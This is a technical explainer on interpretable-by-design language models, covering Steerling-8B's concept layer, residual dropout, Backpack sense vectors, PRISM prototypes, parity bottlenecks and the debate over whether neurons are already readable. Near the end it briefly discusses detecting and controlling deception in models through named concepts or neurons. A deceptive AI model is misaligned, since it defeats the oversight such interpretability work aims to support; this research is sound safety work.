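The model then adds the three parts together again and calculates the logits from the sum. Since a logit is a sum of products, it splits in the same way. The logit of token y is

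ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y,

where W_y is the stored list for that token.

Suppose the hidden state h has two numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2.0, 1.0), and the model is filling the blank in "The jury reached its …". The known concept "court rulings" has an activation of 0.8 and the embedding (1.5, 0.5), so it contributes (1.2, 0.4). "Formal tone" has an activation of 0.4 and the embedding (0.5, 1.0), so it contributes (0.2, 0.4). A single unknown concept contributes (0.4, −0.1). These contributions sum to (1.8, 0.7), which leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.3). If the stored lists are (2, 1) for "verdict" and (1, 2) for "result", the logits split as follows.

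| Part | Share of the hidden state | Added to "verdict" | Added to "result" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Formal tone | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Unknown concept | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.0) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The logit of "verdict" is one point higher than that of "result", and the concept "court rulings" accounts for 0.8 of that difference. The concept "formal tone" adds 0.8 to the logit of "verdict" but 1.0 to that of "result", so it makes "verdict" less likely relative to "result".

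The parts always add up to the logit, because the residual is by definition whatever the concepts leave over. This would be true even if the concepts were meaningless and the residual did all the work, so an exact split is no evidence that the concepts matter. (Madsen and colleagues tried a version without a residual, but it was too much weaker.)

A shortcut in the design also makes some residual hard to avoid. Separate embeddings for all the unknown concepts would take about 414 million numbers, but Guide Labs builds each one by mixing the same 256 lists of numbers, which takes about 27 million. The unknown part can therefore vary in at most 256 independent directions out of 4,096. The residual has to hold anything outside those directions that the known concepts also miss.

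### Four losses

Training minimizes the sum of four losses. One of them, the language loss, rewards the model for predicting the right tokens in the fill-in-the-blanks task. This loss does not depend on whether the concept "court rulings" represents court rulings or something else.

The concept loss ties the known concepts to their names. The difficulty is that Atlas labels whole chunks, while the model needs an activation for every token. If a 150-token chunk has the label "court rulings", the label doesn't show which of its words are about court rulings. Guide Labs deals with this by calculating the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's blanks:

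k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t),

where k_t is the concept's activation at blank t. With three blanks and activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.64. If the chunk has the label, the loss is −log 0.64 = 0.45. If it doesn't, the loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02.

The formula also determines which tokens pick up the concept. When the label is present, training raises all three activations by pushing up the scores that the model converts into them. The push on each score is proportional to the token's current activation, so the token at 0.5 gets five times the push of the token at 0.1, and the concept tends to concentrate on the words where it is already strongest. Over many chunks, words that occur in chunks with the label and rarely in others should end up with the highest activations.

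This isn't guaranteed, though. If 150 blanks each have an activation of only 0.01, the formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.78, so the model can match a label fairly well without locating the concept at any particular blank. Ismail and colleagues also say that a concept without a label counts as unknown, not absent, but the loss they describe still lowers its activation, which trains the model to miss concepts that the annotator missed.

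Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002 for the finished model. This is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk, so a model can have a low loss without detecting the concepts that are present. The annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk in its test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The release post from Guide Labs gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, compared with 50% for guessing. However, Guide Labs presumably checked the model against Atlas's labels and not against a person's judgement.

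The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones leave out. Suppose the chunk in the jury example is labeled "court rulings" but not "formal tone". With activations that match these labels perfectly (1 and 0), the known part would be (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting this from the hidden state of (2.0, 1.0) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which is the target for the unknown part. The actual unknown part is (0.4, −0.1), so the squared error is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37.

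An unknown concept could still duplicate a known one. The independence loss discourages this by penalising the model when numbers in the known part rise and fall together with numbers in the unknown part. It serves the same purpose as Sun and colleagues' adversarial classifier, but it compares the two parts directly instead of training a classifier. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown concepts, so these must adjust to the known ones.

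Like Sun and colleagues' classifier, the independence loss detects only linear relationships, which Madsen and colleagues consider sufficient because the output layer is also linear. It was the hardest of the four losses to keep low, and it rose sharply in the final third of pretraining. By then, the training program was replacing close to 80% of tokens with blanks and giving the model less help from the true labels. Madsen and colleagues think this combination made the known and unknown concepts overlap. Further training reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but it rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. The instruction-following version therefore separates known and unknown concepts less cleanly than the version before it.

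### From true labels to predicted ones

Early in training, the model's concept activations are little better than guesses. If it had to predict words from them, it would learn to do so without relying on them. Madsen and colleagues therefore begin by using the true labels. At each training step, with probability α, they replace the predicted known part with the one that the labels imply. In the jury example, this means using (1.5, 0.5) instead of the predicted (1.4, 0.8). They similarly replace the predicted unknown part with its target, (0.5, 0.5).

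At first α is 1, so the model always gets the true values. During pretraining, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens, α falls to 0.5. Going lower at this stage made the known concepts match their names less well and didn't make the model more capable. In the next stage, mid-training, α falls to 0 for the known concepts and is 0 throughout for the unknown ones. It must reach 0 before the model is used, because nobody supplies true labels then.

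The true labels also protect against leakage, because while they replace the predicted activations, the language loss can't train those activations to carry extra information. Once the model relies on its own predictions, the language loss can reward it for encoding such information in them. For example, slightly raising "court rulings" in texts about American courts might help the model choose the right spelling. Koh and colleagues could avoid this in image recognition by training the two stages separately. In Steerling-8B, the incentive returns during mid-training, and the concept loss is the main safeguard against leakage.

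### Fewer concepts per prediction

Even an exact breakdown is hard to read if it has 135,000 entries. Most of them will be close to zero, but small contributions from thousands of concepts can add up. During mid-training, which covered another 150 billion tokens, Madsen and colleagues therefore limited each prediction to the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest activations. They also dropped the residual more often, in 30% of cases instead of 10%, to make the model put more information into its concepts. (Mid-training also included short phases that taught the model to respond when someone edits a concept.)

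A person who wants to understand why the model chose a token now has at most 160 concepts to look at, about 0.1% of the total. That is a big improvement, but 160 is still a lot for one word, and four-fifths of the places are for concepts that nobody named in advance. The limit applies to each token separately, so a whole sentence may involve many more concepts.

### What a user sees

In the demonstration that accompanied the release, a person clicks on a highlighted chunk of the model's output. According to Guide Labs, a panel then shows which words in the prompt influenced the chunk, which concepts contributed to it, and what kinds of training data it resembles. The concepts cover tone, such as "clinical", and content, such as "Genetic alteration methodologies".

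Concept attribution is used to rank the concepts. For each concept, the program sums the amounts that the concept added to the logits of the tokens the model wrote in the chunk. If "court rulings" added 2.8 to the logit of "verdict", 0.3 to that of the next token and −0.1 to that of the one after, its total for the three tokens is 3.0. The totals are exact, but a concept can have a small total despite large contributions if the positive and negative ones cancel out.

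They also cover only the words the model wrote, not the alternatives. In the jury example, "formal tone" would rank second with 0.8, even though it favoured "result" over "verdict". A high rank therefore shows that a concept raised the score of the chosen words, but not that it was the reason the model chose them. To find that out, one would need to compare the concept's contributions to the chosen words with its contributions to the likely alternatives, which are easy to calculate with the same formula.

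Input attribution measures how much each word in the prompt mattered. Madsen and colleagues define it as the change in a logit when the mask token replaces the word. They estimate this change with a technique called integrated gradients, which gradually turns the mask token's embedding into the word's embedding and measures how steeply the logit rises along the way:

φ = (1/S) × Σ (T_word − T_mask) · ∇ℓ_y.

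T_word and T_mask are the two embeddings, S is the number of steps, and ∇ℓ_y is the slope of the logit at each step. One step isn't enough. For example, if the word's embedding is the single number 2, the mask token's is 0 and the logit is the square of the embedding, then masking the word lowers the logit from 4 to 0, so the right answer is 4. With one step, the slope at the word itself is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 8, twice the correct value. With 100 steps, the average slope is 2.02 and the estimate is 4.04.

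Only the two ends of this path seem to be states on which the model was trained, although Madsen and colleagues claim this of the whole path. The training text contains either the word or the mask token, never a mixture, so the steps in between are outside its training data, much like the zeros and padding tokens that the design was meant to avoid. For an important case, it would be safer to mask the word and run the model again, though even this can understate the word's influence. If a prompt mentions both a judge and a jury, removing either one may change little, because the other still makes it clear that the text is about a trial.

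Ismail and colleagues also apply integrated gradients to a concept's activation instead of a token's logit. This shows which words in the prompt activated the concept, so a person can trace the path from prompt to concepts to output. It is probably most useful when a concept is unexpected. For example, if the concept "court rulings" contributed to an answer about a baking contest, a person could check whether the word "judge" in the prompt had activated it. The link from concepts to output is exact, but the link from prompt to concepts is only an estimate.

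## Concepts learned first and named afterwards

Atlas's list contains only what Mistral tagged in the training text, plus the few labels that Guide Labs added by hand. Other designs let the model learn its own variables first, and a person or another language model names them afterwards. This can reveal concepts that nobody would have thought to list. But training does not tie these variables to their names, so each name is a guess that someone has to check.

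Despite their name, Meta's Large Concept Models (2024) do not belong in this category. They treat the embedding of a whole sentence as a concept, and predict the next embedding instead of the next token. A decoder can turn an embedding back into a sentence, but the embedding's individual numbers have no names for a person to read or edit. In the position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026), Shani warns that people easily confuse working above the level of tokens with working with human concepts.

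### Steerling-8B's unknown concepts

Steerling-8B learned about three-quarters of its concepts without labels, and these are called unknown concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them by the tokens they favour. The method multiplies a concept's embedding by the stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, then ranks the tokens by the result. If "colour", "favourite" and "organise" ranked highest, a person would probably name the concept "British spelling".

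Guide Labs found separate concepts for British spelling, words meaning "you" in six languages, typographical errors and broken Unicode (characters that a computer has garbled). Atlas would probably have missed most of these, because it labels chunks of text by topic, purpose and tone.

The top tokens show what a concept makes the model more likely to write, but not when the concept is active. A concept that favours British spellings might be active throughout any article about Britain, or only immediately before a word with two spellings. Its top tokens could be the same in both cases.

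Guide Labs compared the unknown concepts with the known ones using a coherence score computed from three measures of the model's internal representations. Most known concepts scored about 0.35 to 0.45, and most unknown ones about 0.20 to 0.30. A language model also rated how crisp each concept was, based on the concept's top tokens and label. Most concepts in both groups got 7 or 8 out of 10.

Guide Labs concludes that the unknown concepts aren't filler, which seems right for the examples it gives. But the ratings add little support, because they barely distinguish two groups whose computed coherence clearly differs. The language model that rated them may be good at finding a theme in any list of words. Rating random directions in Guide Labs' model would show how much of the score comes from that.

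### Sense vectors for each word

Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, attach their variables to words. Each word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, 16 in the main experiments, which are lists of numbers that stay the same in every context. An ordinary network reads the text and decides how much weight each sense of each word should get. The model then adds up the weighted senses, so the logit of token y is

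ℓ_y = Σ_i Σ_s α_is × (C_is · W_y),

where C_is is sense s of the i-th word in the text, α_is is its weight, which is never negative, and W_y is the stored list for token y.

This sum has no residual, so every contribution to the logit comes from a sense of some word. A person can find out what a sense does by looking at the tokens it favours, as with Steerling-8B's unknown concepts. The senses don't match those in a dictionary. One may favour words on related topics, while another favours the second half of a word that the tokeniser has split. The weights are harder to understand, because they come from a network as opaque as any other. A person can see that a sense of "bank" raised the logit of "loan", but not why the model gave that sense so much weight.

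Hewitt and colleagues trained a Backpack with 170 million parameters that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small, an ordinary model with 124 million. Its sense vectors did better than the word vectors of an ordinary model with six billion parameters on tests of which words are similar in meaning. This is good evidence that the sense vectors capture word meanings, but weaker evidence about concepts like sarcasm, which belong to a whole passage and have no vector of their own in this design.

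### Prototypes from the training text

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, a project of Harvard and Guide Labs, tie each variable to examples instead of words. The variables in their model, PRISM, are prototypes, which are lists of numbers as long as the hidden state. At each position the model calculates the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each prototype. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model keeps only the most similar prototypes, 32 out of 16,384 in the largest version, and the logit is

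ℓ_y = Σ_i a_i × (p_i · W_y) + ε · W_y,

where p_i is a prototype, a_i its similarity to the hidden state and ε a residual, as in Steerling-8B.

In one example, a small PRISM trained on simple children's stories predicts the word that follows "a little" in a sentence about how a broken thing can be fixed. One prototype raises the logit of "bit", another raises the logits of "help" and "work", and a third raises the logits of "love", "care" and "effort". For each prototype, a person can look up the training passages that produced the most similar hidden states.

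Two extra losses keep the prototypes close to real text. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the current batch of training text, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. Without these losses, the prototype that contributed most to "cake" in a sentence about a birthday favoured "tiger", "gorilla", "child" and "cat", whereas with them it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". They hardly affected how well the model predicted text. Many sets of variables can therefore support equally good predictions, and designers can choose a readable set while giving up little accuracy, at least for children's stories.

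Ley and colleagues also tested how much the predictions depend on the prototypes. The model's perplexity on new stories rose from about 3.5 to 6.6 when they removed the residual, and to about 11,000 when they removed the prototypes. The second increase is so much larger partly because training keeps the residual small, so removing the prototypes removes most of the hidden state. Still, the test shows that the predictions don't depend mainly on the residual. The difference was almost as large for the model without the extra losses, whose prototypes were much harder to read, so a model can depend heavily on variables that nobody can name.

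Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, names the prototypes from their top tokens and summaries of the closest training passages. Ley and colleagues intend the names only as lightweight summaries, and some are loose. The prototype named "psychological concepts" favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership", and its closest passages end in phrases like "build a sense of". A better name might be "what follows 'a sense of'". Suppressing this prototype would probably not stop the model it belongs to from discussing psychology.

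Another prototype, "year numbers", has a clear name, but it doesn't identify the correct year, which matters for hallucination. One of its closest passages breaks off just before the year America entered the Second World War. The prototype's top tokens are 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939 and 1940, in that order. It makes a wartime year likely, but something else has to supply 1941.

The link to training text has another use, which is to estimate which passages made an output more likely. A standard way to score the influence of a training position s on a prediction q is

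S = g_q · H⁻¹ g_s,

where g_q and g_s describe how small changes to the model's numbers would affect the two predictions, and H describes how those changes interact. For an ordinary model this involves all the parameters. In PRISM, Ley and colleagues consider only changes to the prototypes, and each training position affects only the few that were active there. They can store a short record of these in advance, which made scoring 470 times faster than a leading method for ordinary models on the same graphics card.

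The two methods ranked many of the same passages highly. But Ley and colleagues don't treat the older method as ground truth, so this overlap doesn't show that the passages caused the output. Retraining the model without the passages would test that more directly.

Finally, Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a finished model. These prototypes ended up much further from real text than those in a model trained with prototypes from the start, with a similarity score of at most 0.47 compared with 0.99. This supports building concepts in early. But they trained only the prototypes, the output layer and sometimes a small adapter. Retraining the whole model, as Sun and colleagues did when they added their concept layer, might have narrowed the gap.

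### Features with fixed directions

All these designs explain the last step, from the hidden state to the logits. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, try to make the earlier steps readable too. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Mack and colleagues add a bottleneck before every MLP to describe the hidden state with a few active features from a very large set.

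A learned dictionary of this size in every layer would take too much memory, so they calculate each feature's direction from its number. They write the number in binary, and a fixed rule picks out some of the digits for each entry of the direction. The entry is positive if an even number of those digits are ones, and negative otherwise.

For example, in a hidden state with four numbers, the four rules might pick out the first binary digit, the first and third, the second, and the second and third. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so the number of 1s in each selection is 1, 2, 0 and 1. Odd counts give −½ and even counts give ½, so the feature's direction is (−½, ½, ½, −½). Feature 6 is 110, and the same rules give (−½, −½, −½, −½). The products of the matching entries add up to zero, so the two features are at right angles and don't interfere with each other. In the real models, which have 1,024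 or 2,048 numbers per hidden state, any two features are guaranteed to be nearly at right angles.

A feature's direction therefore has no meaning at first. The model learns to use it during training, because the MLP receives only what passes through the bottleneck. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they treat each sign as a separate feature.

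The researchers trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared their features with those that sparse autoencoders found in ordinary models of similar ability. A simple classifier detected known properties of a text slightly better when it used a few parity features (80%, against 79% with the better autoencoder). The parity features also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases where it should because a narrower feature activates instead. Changing the model's answer on three standard tasks also took fewer edits.

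Naming was the exception. In the usual test, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Parity features scored 0.80 on this test, while the two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89, so a variable that the model must use isn't necessarily easy to put into words.

Mack and colleagues' claim that no hidden channel can influence the MLPs holds only within a single layer. Attention has no bottleneck and reads the full hidden state, so information can move between positions without passing through a feature. In early experiments, bottlenecks before attention gave similar predictive performance but made the features less interpretable. Even the chosen design takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability.

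### Why not read a finished model?

Drawbacks like these are worth accepting only if people can't interpret ordinary models well enough. Madsen and colleagues argue that they can't, because ordinary training does nothing to connect an explanation with the computation it is supposed to explain. They object to probes because the model may not use the information a probe detects. That is a good reason to test whether changing the information changes the output, but not to assume that the model ignores it.

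Shani cites large comparisons in which researchers repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, and only a fraction of the features consistently reappeared. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model also got different results, and that attempts to use the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

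Guide Labs attributes the disagreement to the infinitely many ways to split a hidden state into parts. For example, the hidden state (3, 1) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), and we can't tell from the numbers alone which split matches the model's computation. An autoencoder is trained to favor splits with few active features, but evidently this often isn't enough to single one out.

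Shani also reports that the features that reappear fall mostly within a fairly small set that matters for how the model works, so not every feature is arbitrary. Researchers could train several autoencoders and trust mainly the features they share.

The same objection may apply to concepts that a model learns without labels. Nothing in Steerling-8B's training determines which unknown concepts it learns, so a second training run might produce a different set. PRISM's prototypes have to stay close to real text, but many different sets of prototypes could do that. Known concepts should be more stable because they have labels. Shani says that extending seed tests from post-hoc methods to concept bottlenecks remains an open challenge. Testing a model the size of Steerling-8B would mean repeating a very expensive training run, but the tests could start with smaller models.

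Tests against random baselines raise doubts about how researchers measure readability. Mack and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who replaced the directions or activations of an autoencoder's features with random ones. These baselines matched fully trained autoencoders at describing features in words, detecting properties of a text and changing the model's output through edits. In another experiment, autoencoders trained on untrained language models with random weights got description scores close to those for trained models.

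One possible explanation is that the text already contains strong patterns. Even a random network responds differently to French and computer code, so a feature can look meaningful without reflecting anything the network learned. The results show that a good score on these tests is not enough to tell whether a feature is meaningful, but they don't show that all the features found in trained models are meaningless.

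That is also a problem for the built-in designs, because their developers use similar tests. Mack and colleagues answer that the MLP must use their features, whatever the scores are. This reasonably addresses the worry that the features are irrelevant to the computation, but not the worry that they are named wrongly. Testing random features on the three editing tasks would also help, because ordinary sparse autoencoders may be easy to beat.

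### The claim that neurons are already readable

In his October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a different argument against the designers' case. He argues that the neurons of ordinary models, the individual units inside their MLPs, are mostly readable as they are. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron.

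Cammarata had helped promote that explanation. One of its best-known examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann. Passages from the essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describe a neuron in a language model that mostly responded to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

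Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Unlike superposition, this process groups patterns for a reason that a person may be able to find.

His main figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, calling them poles, much as Mack and colleagues split their features in two. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

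If he is right, two of the objections to post-hoc methods are much weaker. Neurons are part of the model's own computation, so they can't be artifacts of a second network, and they don't depend on an autoencoder's random seed. It is still unclear whether his descriptions are accurate and complete.

The improvement over earlier work is smaller than it may look. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Mowshowitz cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. The main concern with this estimate is what counts as one main meaning, since the margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points.

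Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. A sympathetic explanation of Cammarata's idea in the newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates the problem. It describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The link to Italy may be a real insight into the neuron, but a clever enough person or language model can find a common theme in almost any list.

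Researchers can tell the difference by using the description to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. The V-shape explanation does well on this test because it covers pool tables and excludes the dobermann. But a few successful examples don't show that the same is true of 90% of neuron poles. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. He also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, which the paper is supposed to cover in more detail.

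Nanda also objects that, even if most of the descriptions were right, a person may understand part of what a neuron does and still miss something important, because neurons work in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks. The unexplained 2–4% could matter for the same reason.

Cammarata doubts that researchers can simply look for "deception" among the neurons. He expects deceptive behaviour to involve many smaller components, and thinks it may be easier to map the whole network than to pick out the relevant part. Many of the neurons he describes are very specific, such as one for the satisfaction of finding that a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Making a model less deceptive might require finding and adjusting thousands of them, and later layers would transform the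 effects of those adjustments before they reached the output.

A concept layer offers a much simpler control, with one named variable whose direct effect on each logit is known. But if Cammarata is right about how models represent deception, a single "deception" variable may capture only part of it.

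## Whether predictions rest on the named concepts

A variable named "deception" is useful only if the model's predictions depend on it and it represents deception. These are the first two premises of the safety argument. Madsen and colleagues divide them into five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. Steerling-8B meets some of these conditions by design. Whether it meets the others depends on what it learned, and there is less evidence that it does.

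### The five conditions

The table applies each condition to the jury example, in which the concept "court rulings" has an activation of 0.8 and adds 2.8 to the logit of "verdict".

| Condition | What it requires | In the jury example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model computes its output from the variable | "Court rulings" is part of the sum that gives the logit |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it | Halving the activation lowers the logit by 1.4 |
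| Validity | The edit leaves the model in a state that its training covered | An activation of 0.4 is in the normal range, and one of 50 is not |
| Interpretation | The description fits what the variable carries | The variable carries information about court rulings and nothing else |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a given share of the prediction, and the designers report the rest | The concepts supply 4.3 of the 5.0 points |

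Agreement has a precise definition. For every edit of the permitted kind,

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where both changes are in the logit and ξ is a tolerance. In a model whose logits are sums of concept contributions, ξ can be zero. Coverage has a threshold too, and the definition leaves both numbers open. A model whose concepts account for 87% of its predictions is inherently interpretable if the threshold is 85% but not if it is 95%.

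Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness. The distinction is useful because a variable can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful, like the "sports" variable that also carries information about gender.

They also say that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". The conditions apply to specific questions about an output, such as how much each concept added to a logit, and not to every neuron or attention head. The concept module holds about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the 32 layers before it. A person can therefore see how much "court rulings" added to the logit for "verdict", but not how those layers computed that the text was about a court.

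### Why an exact breakdown proves little

Nativeness and agreement look easy for Steerling-8B to meet, since it adds up its concepts to get each logit. The residual complicates this. It is whatever the known part, k̂, and the unknown part, û, leave over from the hidden state, h:

ε = h − k̂ − û.

The output layer receives the sum of all three parts, which is

k̂ + û + ε = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

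The concepts cancel out. The output layer gets exactly the hidden state it would have received if there were no concept layer.

The jury example shows how little this constrains the concepts. The embedding of "court rulings" was (1.5, 0.5). Suppose we replace it with the arbitrary numbers (−3, 7) and keep the hidden state at (2.0, 1.0). The concept now contributes (−2.4, 5.6), and the residual changes from (0.2, 0.3) to (3.8, −4.9) to make up the difference. The new breakdown is also exact, and the model's predictions are the same, with logits of 5.0 for "verdict" and 4.0 for "result". But "court rulings" now adds 0.8 to "verdict" and 8.8 to "result", so it seems to be strong evidence for the wrong word.

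Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the identity in an appendix. The description of the released software, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, gives the same structure. The known features, the unknown part and a term called epsilon add up to a "composed" state, which the output layer turns into logits. But the description gives this sum as only approximately equal to the hidden state, so it doesn't show whether the code follows the identity exactly. Anyone with an 18-gigabyte graphics card could check, because the package can output both states for a piece of text. If the identity holds, they should match apart from rounding.

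The limit of 160 concepts per prediction doesn't change the prediction as long as the residual is kept, because the residual picks up whatever the limit cuts off. Similarly, if someone halves the activation of "court rulings" and the program then recalculates the residual, the residual grows by exactly as much as the concept's contribution shrank, and the logits don't change. For the edit to work, the program has to hold the residual at its old value. The logit of "verdict" then falls from 5.0 to 3.6, as predicted. This match would be just as exact for the arbitrary embedding, so it doesn't show that the concept is a sensible one.

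The identity matters most during training. When the program keeps the residual and uses the model's own concept activations, the language loss is the same whatever the concepts contain, so something other than that loss has to make the model use them.

### Dropping the residual

The main remedy is residual dropout, which removes the residual at random during training so that the model sometimes has to predict words from its concepts alone. In the jury example, two models could both have the hidden state (2.0, 1.0) but differ in how much of it comes from concepts. In the first, the concepts add up to (1.8, 0.7), as before. In the second, they add up to only (0.1, 0.1), and the residual supplies the rest. With the residual, both models give "verdict" a logit one point higher than the other word's. Without it, "verdict" still leads by 4.3 to 3.2 in the first model, but both words have a logit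 of 0.3 in the second. Residual dropout therefore penalises only the second model.

Early on, Madsen and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with ones from the true labels, which can have a similar effect if the program doesn't recalculate the residual afterwards. They had stopped doing this replacement by the end of mid-training, so the language loss could affect the concepts mainly when the residual was missing.

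A simpler solution is to remove the residual permanently, which Madsen and colleagues tried on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. With no residual, the concepts accounted for all of the model's predictions, but its loss on new text was worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, it got about 31% right, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual and 25% for guessing. Madsen and colleagues decided that removing the residual wasn't worth the loss of ability, particularly as they didn't know how that loss would grow in a larger model. Steerling-8B therefore keeps the residual, a path to the output that no concept describes.

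### How much the concepts contribute

To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues define concept contribution as

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|),

where W_y is the stored list for token y. Each term is the absolute size of one part's contribution to the logit. For "verdict", the known concepts add 3.6, the unknown concept 0.7 and the residual 0.7, so the concept contribution is 4.3/5.0, or 86%.

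Steerling-8B's average concept contribution rose from as low as 62% early in pretraining to 85.1% by the end of pretraining, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction tuning. Some of the remaining residual comes from storing the unknown concepts compactly. In a small test model, concept contribution was about 90% when each unknown concept had its own embedding, compared with 80% for the compact version. Concept contribution also rose with the amount of computation used in training, both in models that generate text from left to right and in models that fill in blanks.

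These figures are good evidence that the predictions don't come almost entirely from the residual, which would be the simplest way for the design to fail. They are much weaker evidence about the first premise, which concerns the named concepts, because the measure adds the known and unknown parts together. A model in which the known concepts supplied 4.2 points and the unknown ones 0.1 would get the same score as a model with these numbers reversed. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable paired with a description, but the 101,196 unknown concepts had no descriptions during training. The known part's share would be easy to report separately, since the program has to calculate it anyway.

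Using absolute values can also make the concept contribution high when the known and unknown concepts cancel out. For example, if the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%. But the logit is 1, the same as the residual would have produced alone.

The score can also be high when the concepts don't affect which word the model chooses. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. If the concepts add 8 to both "verdict" and "result", while the residual adds 1 to "verdict" and 0 to "result", the concept contribution for "verdict" is 89%, even though only the residual makes "verdict" more likely than "result".

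A better test would remove the known part from the finished model and measure how much worse its predictions become, then do the same for the unknown part and the residual. Ley and colleagues ran a test like this on their prototypes. The test should be fairly reliable for the known part of Steerling-8B, because training used a 10% dropout rate for the known concepts too, so the model had some training in predicting without them. If the model predicted nearly as well without the known part, the first premise would be false for the named concepts, even with a concept contribution of 89%.

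### Overlap between named and unnamed concepts

The known part's share would itself be misleading if an unknown concept duplicated a known one. Part of what the model knows about court rulings might then count towards a variable with no name. To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues use the independence loss, which is

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1)).

Φ and Ψ contain the known and unknown parts at M blanks, with their averages subtracted, and d is the length of the hidden state. The formula multiplies each number in the known part by each number in the unknown part, adds each pair's products over all the blanks, then squares these sums and adds them together.

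For example, suppose each part is a single number, and the known part is −1, −1, 1 and 1 at four blanks. If the unknown part has the same values, the loss is 4²/3, or about 5.3. Opposite values give the same loss, so the formula penalises concepts that cancel each other out as well as ones that duplicate each other. If the unknown part is −1, 1, −1 and 1, it has no linear relationship to the known part, so the loss is zero.

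Steerling-8B's independence loss fell during mid-training but rose to 2.863 after instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues write that it decreases in the last stage, but this must be a slip, because they then say that the known and unknown concepts overlap more. Mid-training probably helped because it added a penalty for overlap between the known concepts and the residual. Madsen and colleagues aren't sure why instruction tuning raised the loss, but they suggest that concepts are harder to predict in a conversation, because an answer can contain quite different concepts from the question, whereas neighbouring passages of ordinary text tend to share them.

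It's hard to tell how serious an independence loss of 2.863 is, because the formula has no upper limit and the result depends on the size of the numbers as well as how closely they are related. If the unknown part in the example had the same pattern as the known part but values twice as large, the loss would rise from 5.3 to 21.3. The loss would also rise if the same pattern continued over more blanks. A correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1, would be easier to compare across training stages.

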